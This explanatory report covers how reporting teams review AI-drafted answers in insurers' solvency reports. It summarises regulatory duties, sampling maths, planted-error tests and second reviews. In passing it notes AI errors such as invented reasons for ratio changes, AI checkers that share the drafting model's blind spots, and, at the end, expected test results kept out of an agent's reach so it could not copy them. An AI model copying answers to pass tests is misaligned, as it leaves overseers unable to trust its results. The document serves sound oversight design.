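Together, the two checks caught 77%, because the first found nothing that the second had missed. Had they been independent, they would have caught about 85%. The 77% is a best case, since the software already had the right passage. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model that reasons step by step, the two checks flagged 68% and 90% of 40 answers.

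A second AI model that reads the same retrieved passages would have the same problem, even if another company developed it. To be more independent, the second model would have to search the original report itself, without information about which passages the first model used.

Even then, the second model's verdicts may be poor. The AI judge in the FinVerify tests rejected about half of the correct subtotals and accepted 120 of the 190 wrong analyses. Most of the models in the earlier test on altered financial statements also flagged nearly everything. Stronger models may judge better, but the experiment with a false error rate showed that AI reviewers can also be misled about how much to check. A firm should therefore measure how often a second model misses errors and raises false alarms on the firm's own documents before relying on its verdicts.

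### Which aid exposes which error?

The table applies these results to the solvency example. Its entries are partly a matter of judgement because no study has compared all the aids on the same financial errors.

| Error | Most useful aid | How the aid can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period: the tool gives last year's 150% | A passage showing the report's date and the column heading, or software that compares periods | The passage comes from last year's report, or the AI model notes the wrong period |
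| Wrong calculation: 104% instead of 140% | Recalculation by software | The inputs are wrong, as when the tool uses only Tier 1 capital |
| Missing fact: the tool says a figure is "not disclosed" | The full report, or a check that the parts add up to the total | The report uses another name for the item, or the item isn't part of any total |
| Invented reason: the ratio fell "because own funds fell" | The figures for both years, side by side | The figures rule out one reason but don't show the real one |

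An AI-written explanation is a poor tool for finding any of these errors, especially an invented reason, because it can add plausible detail to the false account.

Missing facts are hard to notice with any tool that shows only part of the source. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that shows the evidence before the AI's answer, so that people don't start from the answer. Some of the six researchers who tried it noticed gaps in the evidence because they knew the subject. But users had no way to notice that a fact was missing from the evidence if they didn't already know it.

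The reviewer of an SFCR might be an actuary who knows that the insurer signed a large reinsurance contract in November. If a draft explains the change in the capital requirement without mentioning the contract, the actuary can ask why. Software can compare the draft with the report and the ledgers, but it can't detect the omission unless someone has recorded the contract in a source it can access.

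When an AI-generated report gives a false reason for a rise in the capital requirement, finding the real reason requires knowing which risk calculations to open or which colleague to ask. A person also has to decide whether a discrepancy is material and, when two parts of a report disagree, which one is wrong.

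## What do regulators and professional standards ask of the human reviewer?

Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK hold people responsible for a finished report, but none of their main rules specifies how many AI answers someone must check. Whether a person or a machine wrote the draft, the report must be accurate, someone must approve it, and the company must have internal controls that catch errors. Other duties concern the AI system, such as keeping logs or ensuring that a person can stop it. Few of those apply to a tool that answers questions about an SFCR, so the older rules on reports matter more.

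### What Solvency II requires of an insurer's board

Under Solvency II, the board has ultimate responsibility for compliance. The board must approve the Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR), and the insurer must have a written disclosure policy and systems that can produce the required information. The information it sends to its supervisor must be reliable, comprehensible and complete in all material respects. The insurer also needs an effective internal control system and an actuarial function, which coordinates the calculation of insurance liabilities and assesses the data used in it.

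These rules cover generative AI, though they don't mention it. According to *Recital 158* in the AI Act's introductory notes, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, financial firms' existing governance and risk-management rules also apply when the firms use AI.

Directors who approve a report rely on the finance and actuarial staff, and on the controls around them, rather than rechecking each figure. If a tool supplies last year's ratio of 150% instead of the correct 140%, the board is responsible for the error even if no director saw the question or the answer.

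The standard for the finished report is materiality. Information in an SFCR is material if omitting or misstating it could influence the judgement of the people who use the report. This standard allows small errors to remain, but it doesn't set how much a reviewer must check. Solvency II requires that at least two people effectively run an insurer, but that rule covers the management of the company, not the review of a draft.

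### EIOPA's opinion on AI

EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. It affects insurers indirectly, through what their supervisors expect. EIOPA's *Scaling AI in insurance* describes the opinion as especially relevant to uses outside the AI Act's high-risk class, which makes it the closest thing the EU has to an AI rule for SFCR drafting.

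An insurer first assesses the risk of each use and then chooses measures proportionate to that risk. Mondaq's *EIOPA consults on draft opinion on AI governance and risk management*, a summary of the February 2025 draft, lists legal obligations and reputational risks among the factors to assess. Both apply to a tool that drafts SFCR text, even if no customer ever sees the tool.

The measures listed by EIOPA (2025) include record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. DLA Piper (2025) adds that insurers should document these measures, define who does what and apply the measures throughout the AI system's life. According to a one-page summary by the consultancy iason (2025), the governing bodies and the compliance, actuarial and data protection functions hold the oversight roles. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025), which represents actuaries and so has an interest in the conclusion,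 considers them well suited to AI governance because their professional bodies set standards for education and conduct and can discipline members.

Under the draft, an insurer may use human oversight to compensate when an AI system's output cannot be fully explained. This is reasonable for a solvency ratio, because the reviewer can check it against the capital table without knowing how the model produced it. It is much less convincing when the system gives a reason for a change in the ratio, because the reason is harder to check.

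### What the Central Bank of Ireland expects

The Central Bank of Ireland, whose staff took part in the SFCR trial, also supervises insurers' own use of AI. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Regulatory & Supervisory Outlook* (2026) sets four standards for firms that deploy it:

- The AI must suit the business problem.
- Firms should establish clear responsibility, human oversight of decisions and explanations for them.
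- Risk management must match the scale, scope and sensitivity of the use.
- Firms need processes to meet their obligations under the AI Act.

The bank notes that existing regulations already cover many of the risks. It doesn't define how thorough the oversight has to be.

In the Central Bank's survey of insurers, about 85% used AI to some degree and most of that use was not autonomous, according to William Fry's *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter of 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary. Firms were setting up registers of their AI uses and adding AI to their policies. The 85% covers every kind of AI, so it isn't comparable with EIOPA's figures for generative AI. The survey also relies on insurers' own descriptions of their practices.

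The main risks on William Fry's list are cybersecurity, data protection and ethics. The list does not include hallucination, which ranked first in EIOPA's survey. Many Irish insurers also buy ready-made tools, which may make it harder for staff to learn where the tools tend to fail.

The outlook's advice on data quality may be more useful to a reporting team than its AI standards. In its inspections, the Central Bank of Ireland found that staff sometimes don't feel able to point out data they believe is wrong. It expects firms to look for root causes rather than stop at "human error". If an outdated ratio got into an SFCR, the insurer would have to ask why the tool had retrieved the old report, whether the reviewer had enough time, and whether anyone was responsible for checking the date.

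### The AI Act's article on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these texts on what a human overseer must be able to do. It applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording, under which the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
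- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it safely.

The organisation using the system must also appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but awareness of a bias is a weak safeguard. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants left most of the silent errors in place even though the researchers had warned them about the limits of the automatic test. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and gives too little weight to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider has no control over an insurer's reporting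 deadline, for example.

Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for systems that identify someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses the word "separately", because a second person who merely countersigns has not confirmed anything. By that test, the two approvals of the wrong 214% ratio in the earlier example would not count as two checks.

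Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. Under the Act as amended in July 2026, it will cover the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The technical standards meant to make the requirements more concrete are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one had been published, on providers' quality management.

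Firms give "human in the loop" very different meanings. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) collected accounts from 13 banks about credit scoring and fraud detection, but not financial reporting. In some cases, the human's role was limited to explaining a credit decision if the customer asked. That would hardly meet Article 14, because explaining a decision afterwards doesn't let the human override it.

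### Why a tool for reading reports is probably not high-risk

According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside conformity assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, unless it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

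For private financial firms, the main purposes on the list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance (annex reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). A tool that looks up a solvency ratio or drafts an SFCR chapter does neither, so it isn't on the list and doesn't need the exception for low-risk systems.

People sometimes cite another passage, also reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, which states that AI provided for by EU law to calculate insurers' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. It supports the same conclusion, but it concerns AI that calculates capital requirements, not a chatbot that retrieves the result from a report.

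The classification depends on what the system is used for, so a new use can change it. If an insurer let underwriters use its reporting chatbot to assess applicants for life insurance, that use would be high-risk, and the insurer could take on a provider's duties by changing the tool's purpose. Adding a harmless function to a high-risk system doesn't change its classification. William Fry notes that under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), a system for pricing life insurance stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud. The guidelines include a section on life and health insurance, but the May 2026 version was still a draft.

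AI systems outside the high-risk class still have some lighter duties. *The AI Act in the Insurance Sector*, from Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, explains that chatbots and systems that generate text can face disclosure rules, while most other AI is subject only to general requirements. Two of these duties could affect a reporting team.

Employers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Until July 2026, they had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of it. The EU relaxed this requirement because it considered strict obligations unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on smaller ones (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Under the new wording, employers don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

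Since August 2026, organisations must also disclose when AI has generated a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Whether an SFCR is this kind of text is debatable. If it is, the insurer has a reason to keep evidence of the review, although the article sets no standard for how thorough the review must be.

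### What executives sign in the US and the UK

The US holds individuals most directly responsible for a report. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer each certify that they have reviewed the quarterly or annual report. They also certify that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position. Knowingly signing a false certification under the Act's criminal provision carries up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful. An officer who unknowingly certified a chatbot's error wouldn't meet that standard, but the company would still have to correct the filing.

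The officers are also responsible for the controls used to produce the report. Management must assess each year whether internal control over financial reporting works, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on it. An AI tool that drafts a note to the accounts falls within this system if an error in the note could be material.

The required standard is "reasonable assurance", which US law defines as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. Whether a company meets this standard is a matter of judgement, so showing that it checked a fixed percentage of answers isn't enough on its own.

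The UK has no direct equivalent of the two officers' certification. Directors approve the annual accounts and may do so only if they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view. For financial years starting in 2026, the boards of many listed companies are also expected under the UK Corporate Governance Code to declare whether their material controls, including those over reporting, were effective at the balance sheet date. Companies can depart from the code if they explain why. Most of the first declarations will appear in 2027.

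The UK has its own version of the Solvency II rules for insurers but no general AI law like the EU's AI Act. *Learning from your neighbours* (Pantos, 2026) examines which parts of the Act could be adapted for UK insurance supervision.

### Do the rules on models and insurers' AI apply?

In 2011 the US banking authorities issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the competence to find a model's weaknesses, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. A good reviewer of AI drafts needs much the same competence, incentive and influence.

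But the authorities replaced this guidance in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A US bank that uses a chatbot in its reporting therefore has to rely on its general risk management and the internal control rules.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. Since May 2024, its principles on model risk have applied to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, but not to insurers. The principles define a model broadly enough to include one with qualitative output, which could cover a language model that writes text. Under the principles, a named senior manager is accountable for the model risk framework, the bank keeps an inventory of its models, and people independent of the developers validate them.

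In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin specifically on insurers' use of AI. It takes effect only in states that issue it, and about half had done so by 2025. Regulators in those states expect insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, with senior management responsible to the board, and to provide records on request. Under the bulletin, how strict the controls should be depends partly on how far people are involved in the final decision.

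The bulletin mainly addresses decisions that harm consumers. It discusses uses such as marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims and fraud detection, so a tool for drafting financial reports is at the edge of its scope. An insurer that follows it would have useful records of its AI systems but no rule for verifying a figure in a filing.

### Auditors and actuaries

Audit standards are more specific about review than the rules for companies. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) requires the engagement partner, the auditor in charge, to supervise the team's work with help from other senior members. The partner and these members must judge whether the team did and documented the work, whether the work achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusions. The extent of supervision depends on several factors, including the risk of a material misstatement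 and the skills of the person doing the work. If an auditor uses AI to compare a draft with its tables, the partner still supervises that auditor's work.

The audit file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement understand what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and the firm has to keep it for seven years. A file containing only a chatbot's answer that "the figures agree" would not meet this requirement, because that auditor couldn't tell which figures had been compared.

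The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, but the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets audit and actuarial standards there, has similar requirements. Its standard on managing audit quality also warns auditors about automation bias. In June 2025 the FRC published guidance on AI in audits, including how to document the tools, without adding new requirements. It also reviewed the six largest firms and found that they did not formally measure how automated tools affected audit quality. This is one of the few findings about what professional firms actually do, and it suggests that they would struggle to tell whether their own reviewers catch AI errors.

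Actuaries have no separate rulebook for generative AI, so their general standards apply. Under the US standard on modelling, an actuary who relies on someone else's model should make practical efforts to understand its purpose, workings and limitations, and should disclose the reliance if that isn't possible. A language model is an extreme case of a model whose workings the user can't inspect. In the UK, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries requires its members to consider whether someone else should review their work, and whether that person should be independent of it. In both countries, actuaries should also document their work well enough for another qualified person to assess their judgements.

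### Does any of them set a number?

None of these texts sets the share of AI answers a reviewer must check, a minimum checking time or a maximum error rate for regulated reports. The table covers the main texts.

| Text | Who is responsible | What they must be able to do | Record | Amount of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II | The board, with the actuarial function for liabilities | Approve a reliable report and assess the data | Written disclosure policy | Not specified |
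| EIOPA's opinion | People in roles that the insurer defines | Oversee AI in proportion to its risk | Documentation throughout the system's life | Not specified |
| Central Bank of Ireland's standards | People with clear accountability | Oversee and explain decisions | No particular record | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk only, from December 2027) | Trained overseers | Understand, override and stop the system | Logs, for at least six months | Two people, for biometric identification only |
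| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify the report and evaluate controls | Signed certifications and evidence for the evaluation | Reasonable assurance |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | The board | Judge whether material controls work | Declaration in the annual report | Not specified |
| PRA principles (certain banks) | A named senior manager and independent validators | Challenge the model | Inventory of models | Not specified |
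| NAIC bulletin | Senior management | Govern AI that affects consumers | Written programme | Not specified |
| Audit standards | The engagement partner and supervisors | Judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Who did and reviewed the work, and when | Depends on risk |
| Actuarial standards | The actuary, and another reviewer where appropriate | Understand the model's limitations | Enough for another actuary to assess the work | Proportionate |

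Regulators have reasons not to set a fixed share of answers that reviewers must check. The same rules cover small insurers and global banks, and error rates vary so much between tasks that a single share would be too high for simple look-ups and too low for explanations. Firms might also treat the required minimum as all they had to do.

In 1999, SEC staff rejected a similar shortcut used by many accountants, who treated a misstatement of less than 5% as immaterial. The staff warned that a percentage could be a starting point but not the whole analysis. A smaller error can still be material, such as when it turns a loss into a profit. Similarly, an AI error of one percentage point matters more at a solvency ratio of 100% than at 227%.

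Without a required level, each firm must choose how much to check and be able to defend that choice. A supervisor who asks why a firm checked only a tenth of its AI answers will want evidence about the tool's errors and their consequences.

### Can rules on human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. He compared the assumptions in 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms with research on how people work with automated advice, and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. He argued that the policies then create a false sense of security and help justify the use of faulty systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

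The article *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* applies his argument to the AI Act and draws on Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter makes the related complaint that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

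Green was writing about government decisions, often ones based on risk scores, rather than generative AI in finance, but much of his argument applies here too. An analyst who approves 200 AI-written sentences on the evening before a deadline is in a crumple zone, where they can be blamed for errors they had no time to find. The insurer can show the regulator who approved each sentence and when, even though the analyst can't have checked them all. Green's objection also applies to EIOPA's draft suggestion that human oversight can make up for poor explainability, unless the insurer shows that its reviewers can find the errors.

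Supporters of named responsibility can reply that it gives firms a reason to build checks that work. A chief financial officer who has to certify the accounts can hire reviewers, buy better tools, move a deadline or ban AI from a chapter. Green's caseworkers usually have no such power. An experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 gives this reply some support. Students using a flawed automated aid in a flight simulation made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other things, such as speed. The participants weren't finance professionals, but the result suggests that the effect of accountability depends heavily on what people are accountable for.

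US rules on internal control also partly answer Green's objection, because an auditor who gives an opinion on a company's controls must test whether they work. In 2013 PCAOB staff warned auditors that a reviewer's signature alone is little or no evidence that the review was effective. Auditors have to find out what the reviewer compared, what would have made the reviewer investigate, and whether the check was precise enough to catch a material error. Auditors who applied that test to AI drafts would expose the analyst with 200 approvals.

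Holding executives responsible for what they approve is a weaker incentive to check it when errors are unlikely to be discovered. A wrong explanation in an SFCR may never come to light, unlike the Big Four's invented footnotes. Responsibility can also pass down to junior staff. The board asks the finance director for assurance, the finance director asks the manager, and the manager asks the analyst, who has the least time and the least power to change the tool.

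Before an organisation adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way it proposes. An executive could still be made responsible, and would have something better to rely on than a list of approvals. Financial regulators already expect firms to test important models and controls, but none of the texts in the table requires an insurer to measure what share of a chatbot's errors its reviewers catch.

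## How should a reporting team set its level of checking and keep to it?

The law rarely specifies how many AI answers a person must check, so a reporting team has to choose a level. It can check every answer in full, check in proportion to risk, or let software pass routine answers and send people the exceptions. No study has compared these approaches among finance professionals, so the case for each rests on professional guidance, simulations and evidence from other fields.

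### Everything, the risky answers or the exceptions?

Full checking appeals most to professions in which someone signs the work. Odozi (2025) argues in *After the headlines*, written with an ethics working party of UK actuaries, that whoever signs off must ensure the work is accurate, so careful checking is "not optional". For a tool that reads insurers' annual reports, Hatzesberger and Nonneman's minimum control is to check every extracted figure against the source. They also want people to review everything AI writes for an SFCR.

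A team that checks everything doesn't need to know the tool's error rate or guess which answers are wrong. Ahuja adds that when checking an answer is much quicker than producing it, as in copying figures from a document, a tool saves time even if the team checks every answer. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) suggests that auditors who check all of a research tool's outputs against the cited sources may need to document less about the tool.

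Full checking would lose its main advantage if people who had to check everything did it badly. The programmers described earlier nearly always made an extra check but still left most of the silent errors in place. If reviewers with two hours caught more serious errors by concentrating on half of the answers, a rule to check them all would let more of those errors through. Nobody has run that comparison on financial reports.

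The second position is to check in proportion to risk. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for the technical teams of audit firms, leaves the extent of review to professional judgement. The extent depends on how likely errors are to remain after the firm's other controls and how much they would harm the audit.

Two hypothetical cases from the FRC show how much the level of checking can vary. In one, a tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still reads all the minutes because the firm doubts that current models are consistent enough. In the other, a tool scores contracts for the risk of misstated revenue, and auditors test those above a threshold. They consider whether the overall result fits what they know about the company instead of reviewing each score, and the tool refers uncertain cases to a person.

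This approach concentrates checking where an error would matter most. It fails if the team can't tell which answers are risky, or if an answer later moves into a different class. For example, a manager might copy a sentence from an internal note into the SFCR a week later.

The third position is to let automatic checks pass routine answers. *The most useful question about AI in audit* (Schindler, 2026) argues that an audit stays defensible when the firm knows which answers to hand back to a person. Hong Kong's banking regulator is exploring "A.I. vs A.I." controls with banks, but has not concluded that software can replace human review (HKMA, 2025).

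AI flags can lower the cost of checking. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated ways of finding mistakes in US food benefit payments. When ordinary checks by people succeeded 80% of the time, reviewing the riskiest categories brought all 27 jurisdictions below the target error rate, as did combining AI flags with ordinary review. But review by risk alone cost a median of 2.8 times as much as the combination. People still had a role because the AI couldn't detect some kinds of error.

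This position would fail if the tool and its checker shared the same errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) simulated AI workers that vote on each answer. Each worker was normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten a shared failure made them all much more likely to be wrong. When that failure raised each worker's error rate to 90%, 24% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Checking the answers with the closest votes left 10.0% of all answers wrong, compared with 9.4% when the same number were checked at random.

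A checker with the same blind spot doesn't help either. In a milder version of the simulation, 11.6% of answers were wrong without checking. When the checker failed in every case of shared failure, 11.8% were wrong even after every answer was checked.

In financial reporting, a misleading table or an outdated report in the tool's library could cause a shared failure of this kind. Until a team has tested its automatic check on its own documents, the check is more useful as an aid to a human reviewer.

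### Turning risk into a procedure

Hatzesberger and Nonneman list four controls for insurers that use generative AI: criteria for accepting an output, thresholds for human review, logs, and a way to fall back on work without AI. A reporting team could build them into six steps:

1. **Sort the answers by use and materiality before drafting starts.** A figure for publication belongs in a stricter class than a note for a colleague. An answer that gets a new use moves to the class for that use, and someone checks it again.
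2. **Fix the check for each class.** For a published ratio, the reviewer opens the table, compares the entity, date, unit and label, and recalculates the ratio. For a reason, the reviewer also needs the figures for both years and evidence of the cause.
3. **Name a reviewer who did not write the request.**
4. **Record the source and the correction.** The record gives the page or ledger entry, what the reviewer changed and why. The system logs the request, the model version, the retrieved passages and the original answer.
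5. **Count errors by type**, as a share of the answers checked in each class.
6. **Decide in advance what triggers a fallback**, such as an error in a sample or a change of model.

The third step matters because people who know what they meant to ask can overlook a mistake in their wording. In the Irish trial, some participants left a word out of their request, received the wrong figures and submitted them. A colleague who reads both the request and the answer is more likely to notice that they don't match. No study has measured how much this helps with AI answers, and the colleague needs time to learn the background.

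For the fifth step, the FRC distinguishes five kinds of faulty output, which the earlier solvency example can illustrate. A reinsurance contract that doesn't exist is a hallucination, and a missing explanation for the higher capital requirement is an omission. Presenting the Tier 1 ratio of 115% as the solvency ratio is a distortion. "The ratio fell because own funds fell" is faulty reasoning, and a summary that gives 142% when the table gives 140% is an inconsistency. A team might add a sixth type for figures from the wrong period, since these are easy to overlook.

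Different types of error need different remedies. If most errors come from last year's report, the team can remove old reports from the search. If most are omissions, reviewers should read the source before the answer.

Someone senior should set the classes and the triggers, so that an analyst doesn't have to choose between doing the check and meeting the deadline. AB magazine's *Keeping the judgment in AI audits* similarly advises audit firms to have senior management decide how much AI risk to accept, approve the riskier uses, and monitor whether AI is improving quality and not just being used more widely.

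### A pack of 40 answers

A hypothetical team uses AI to draft 40 answers for a quarterly reporting pack. Eight are figures and twelve are statements, all for publication, and the other twenty are internal notes. The team checks everything it will publish and five of the notes, chosen at random.

| Class | Answers | Minutes per check | Answers checked | Time spent | Time if all were checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
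| Published figures | 8 | 4 | 8 | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Published statements | 12 | 6 | 12 | 72 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Internal notes | 20 | 4 | 5 | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Total | 40 | | 25 | 124 minutes | 184 minutes |

Drafting with AI takes 40 minutes, and the same work takes 400 minutes without it, so the team saves 400 − 40 − 124 = 236 minutes. This excludes the time to correct errors and assumes the 400 minutes include any checking the team did before it had AI.

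Checking all 40 answers would still save 176 minutes, about 75% as much time as sampling the notes would. Sampling saves an extra hour a quarter, so a team that finds the sorting and sampling troublesome could reasonably check everything. The case for sampling gets stronger as the number of notes grows.

### What five clean notes can show

If all five notes in the sample are correct, the team can be 95% confident, by the audit rule described earlier, only that the tool gets fewer than about 45% of notes wrong. At that error rate, a random five would still all be correct one time in twenty. To bring the limit below 5%, the team needs to check 59 notes and find no errors. At five a quarter that takes three years, by which time the model will have changed and the early results will be weak evidence about the tool in use.

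*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with sets of claims whose correct labels were known. Partial audits were least informative when a document had only a few hidden errors, which became easier to miss as the document grew. The paper recommends checking more claims in longer documents or limiting document length. A reporting team could ask the tool for three-sentence notes instead of full-page ones.

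Five clean notes are weak evidence because they are compatible with error rates of both 5% and 45%. Whether that matters depends on how much extra work a wrong note causes. Leaving 15 notes unchecked saves 60 minutes. If 5% of notes are wrong, those 15 contain 0.75 errors on average, so skipping them saves time overall as long as each error causes less than 80 minutes of extra work. If 45% are wrong, they contain almost seven errors on average, and skipping them saves time only if each error causes less than nine minutes of extra work.

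A fallback rule gives some protection. Suppose the team checks the other 15 notes whenever it finds an error in the first five. If the tool gets 20% of notes wrong, the team will check all 20 in 67% of quarters. If the tool gets 5% wrong, the team will do so in only 23% of quarters, or about once a year. The team would quickly detect a bad tool but could use a mediocre one for several quarters before noticing its errors.

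The team could also gather the evidence all at once by having the tool answer 59 questions from earlier quarters. Checking the answers at four minutes each would take 236 minutes, exactly the time saved on one pack. That is reasonable if the result holds for a year, but the team would have to repeat at least part of the checking each time the model changes.

### Is the reviewer still finding errors?

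Sampling measures the tool, but the team also depends on its reviewers. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations that use AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works.

Planting errors is the most direct test. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software projects a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for the practice. People are more likely to miss threats when threats are rare, and planting some makes them more common. Planted threats also give screeners feedback that they almost never get from real work, and let the airport measure screeners' performance.

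*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that baggage screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. It also reports laboratory experiments in which planted targets helped people find rare targets. A wrong reason in an SFCR differs from a bomb in a suitcase, but both are rare and easy to miss for someone who has seen hundreds of harmless cases.

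The closest example from finance is a test of software rather than human reviewers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used test data to see whether firms' systems recognise people and companies under sanctions. Its *Sanctions systems and controls* describes an assessment of more than 90 firms. The trade publication A-Team Insight reported that systems found 90% of names that matched the sanctions list exactly, but only 75% of names with small changes, such as a different spelling.

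The gap between 90% and 75% is a reason to avoid easy tests. Catching a planted solvency ratio of 2,040% would show only that the reviewer notices obvious errors. Planted errors are a better test when they resemble the tool's own mistakes, such as giving last year's 150% or the Tier 1 ratio of 115% instead of the current solvency ratio.

In the invented team, a colleague could plant errors in two answers a quarter in the reviewer's copy and keep a list of them. If each error takes 15 minutes to write, record and remove, this takes half an hour a quarter. A planted error could end up in the published report, so nobody should be able to release the text until the colleague has restored the correct answers. The reviewers should know that the team plants errors, but not where.

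Two errors a quarter are too few to grade an individual reviewer. If a reviewer catches all eight in a year, the team can be 95% confident only that the reviewer's true catch rate for such errors is above 69%. The results are more useful for showing which kinds of error the whole team misses.

### Second reviews

In a blind second review, another person checks some of the same answers without seeing what the first reviewer decided. The second reviewer needs the AI's original draft, because the first reviewer's corrections would reveal the errors.

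The evidence for this in finance is mostly guidance. The FRC suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view and compare the AI's output with it, for instance by identifying a company's main risks before reading the AI's list. Lijo's measures of time saved and escaped errors also rely on a blind audit. Neither the FRC nor Lijo has tested how many more errors a reporting team would catch this way.

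Two independent reviews also allow an estimate of the errors that both people missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the first reviewer finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is:

total errors ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Suppose that over a year the first reviewer finds six errors, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10 errors. Together the reviewers found eight, so about two remain. The first reviewer caught three of the five errors that the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 60% for the first reviewer.

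With such small numbers the estimate is rough. It is also too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which is likely for a false explanation that sounds plausible to any actuary. A second review of all 20 published answers would take 104 minutes, almost half the time saved. Reviewing only two figures and three statements would take 26 minutes, but the team would need several years to collect enough errors for the calculation.

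### Source openings and workload

If the tool already records when users open a source, keeping a log takes almost no extra work. In the Federal Reserve trial, such a log showed that the analysts answered most questions without opening the source. If someone approved a published figure without opening its source, the figure should go back for review.

The programming experiment showed that activity in a log doesn't prove that someone checked properly. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, regular AI users described long exchanges in which they approved actions or asked for fixes without thinking about the content. Rewarding reviewers for clicks will probably lead to more clicks, but not necessarily to better checking. Reviewers who work from a printed report or directly in the ledger need another way to record their source.

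Workload limits address one reason people skip checks. GTR's *FCA fires warning over sanctions screening following industry probe* describes a lender where analysts under pressure to meet internal targets bypassed mandatory steps in sanctions checks. They did so despite being finance professionals with a legal duty and a written procedure. This is a single case, and it doesn't show how much work is too much.

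A team can use its own checking times to limit how many checks each reviewer is given. The 25 checks in the example average five minutes, so a reviewer with two hours can do about 24. The analyst in the previous section who approved 200 AI-written sentences in one evening would have needed 20 hours to check them at six minutes each. A limit makes such a shortage of time obvious, but the team then has to find another reviewer, close the draft earlier or publish less AI-written text.

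### When the model changes

A model update can make old test results worthless without the team noticing. Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn that providers sometimes change a model silently. They recommend fixing the exact version where possible, recording it with every output, and repeating a standard set of tests after each change. The FRC also lists a materially different use, signs of poor performance and the passage of time as reasons to put a tool through approval again.

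Financial firms already do this with other software. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) lists retesting after changes to the sanctions list or the matching rules among the effective practices the FCA observed. GTR reports that at one firm, a data feed between two internal systems failed and routine monitoring didn't catch it. The firm discovered the failure only in a later internal review, and then had to examine at length whether it had breached sanctions.

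For the invented team, the 59 questions from earlier quarters can serve as the standard test. They should include the kinds of questions that have misled the tool before, such as those involving a group and an insurer with similar names. The tool must not have access to the correct answers. When Hatzesberger and Nonneman had AI agents translate actuarial code, they stored the expected results separately so that the translating agent couldn't copy them.

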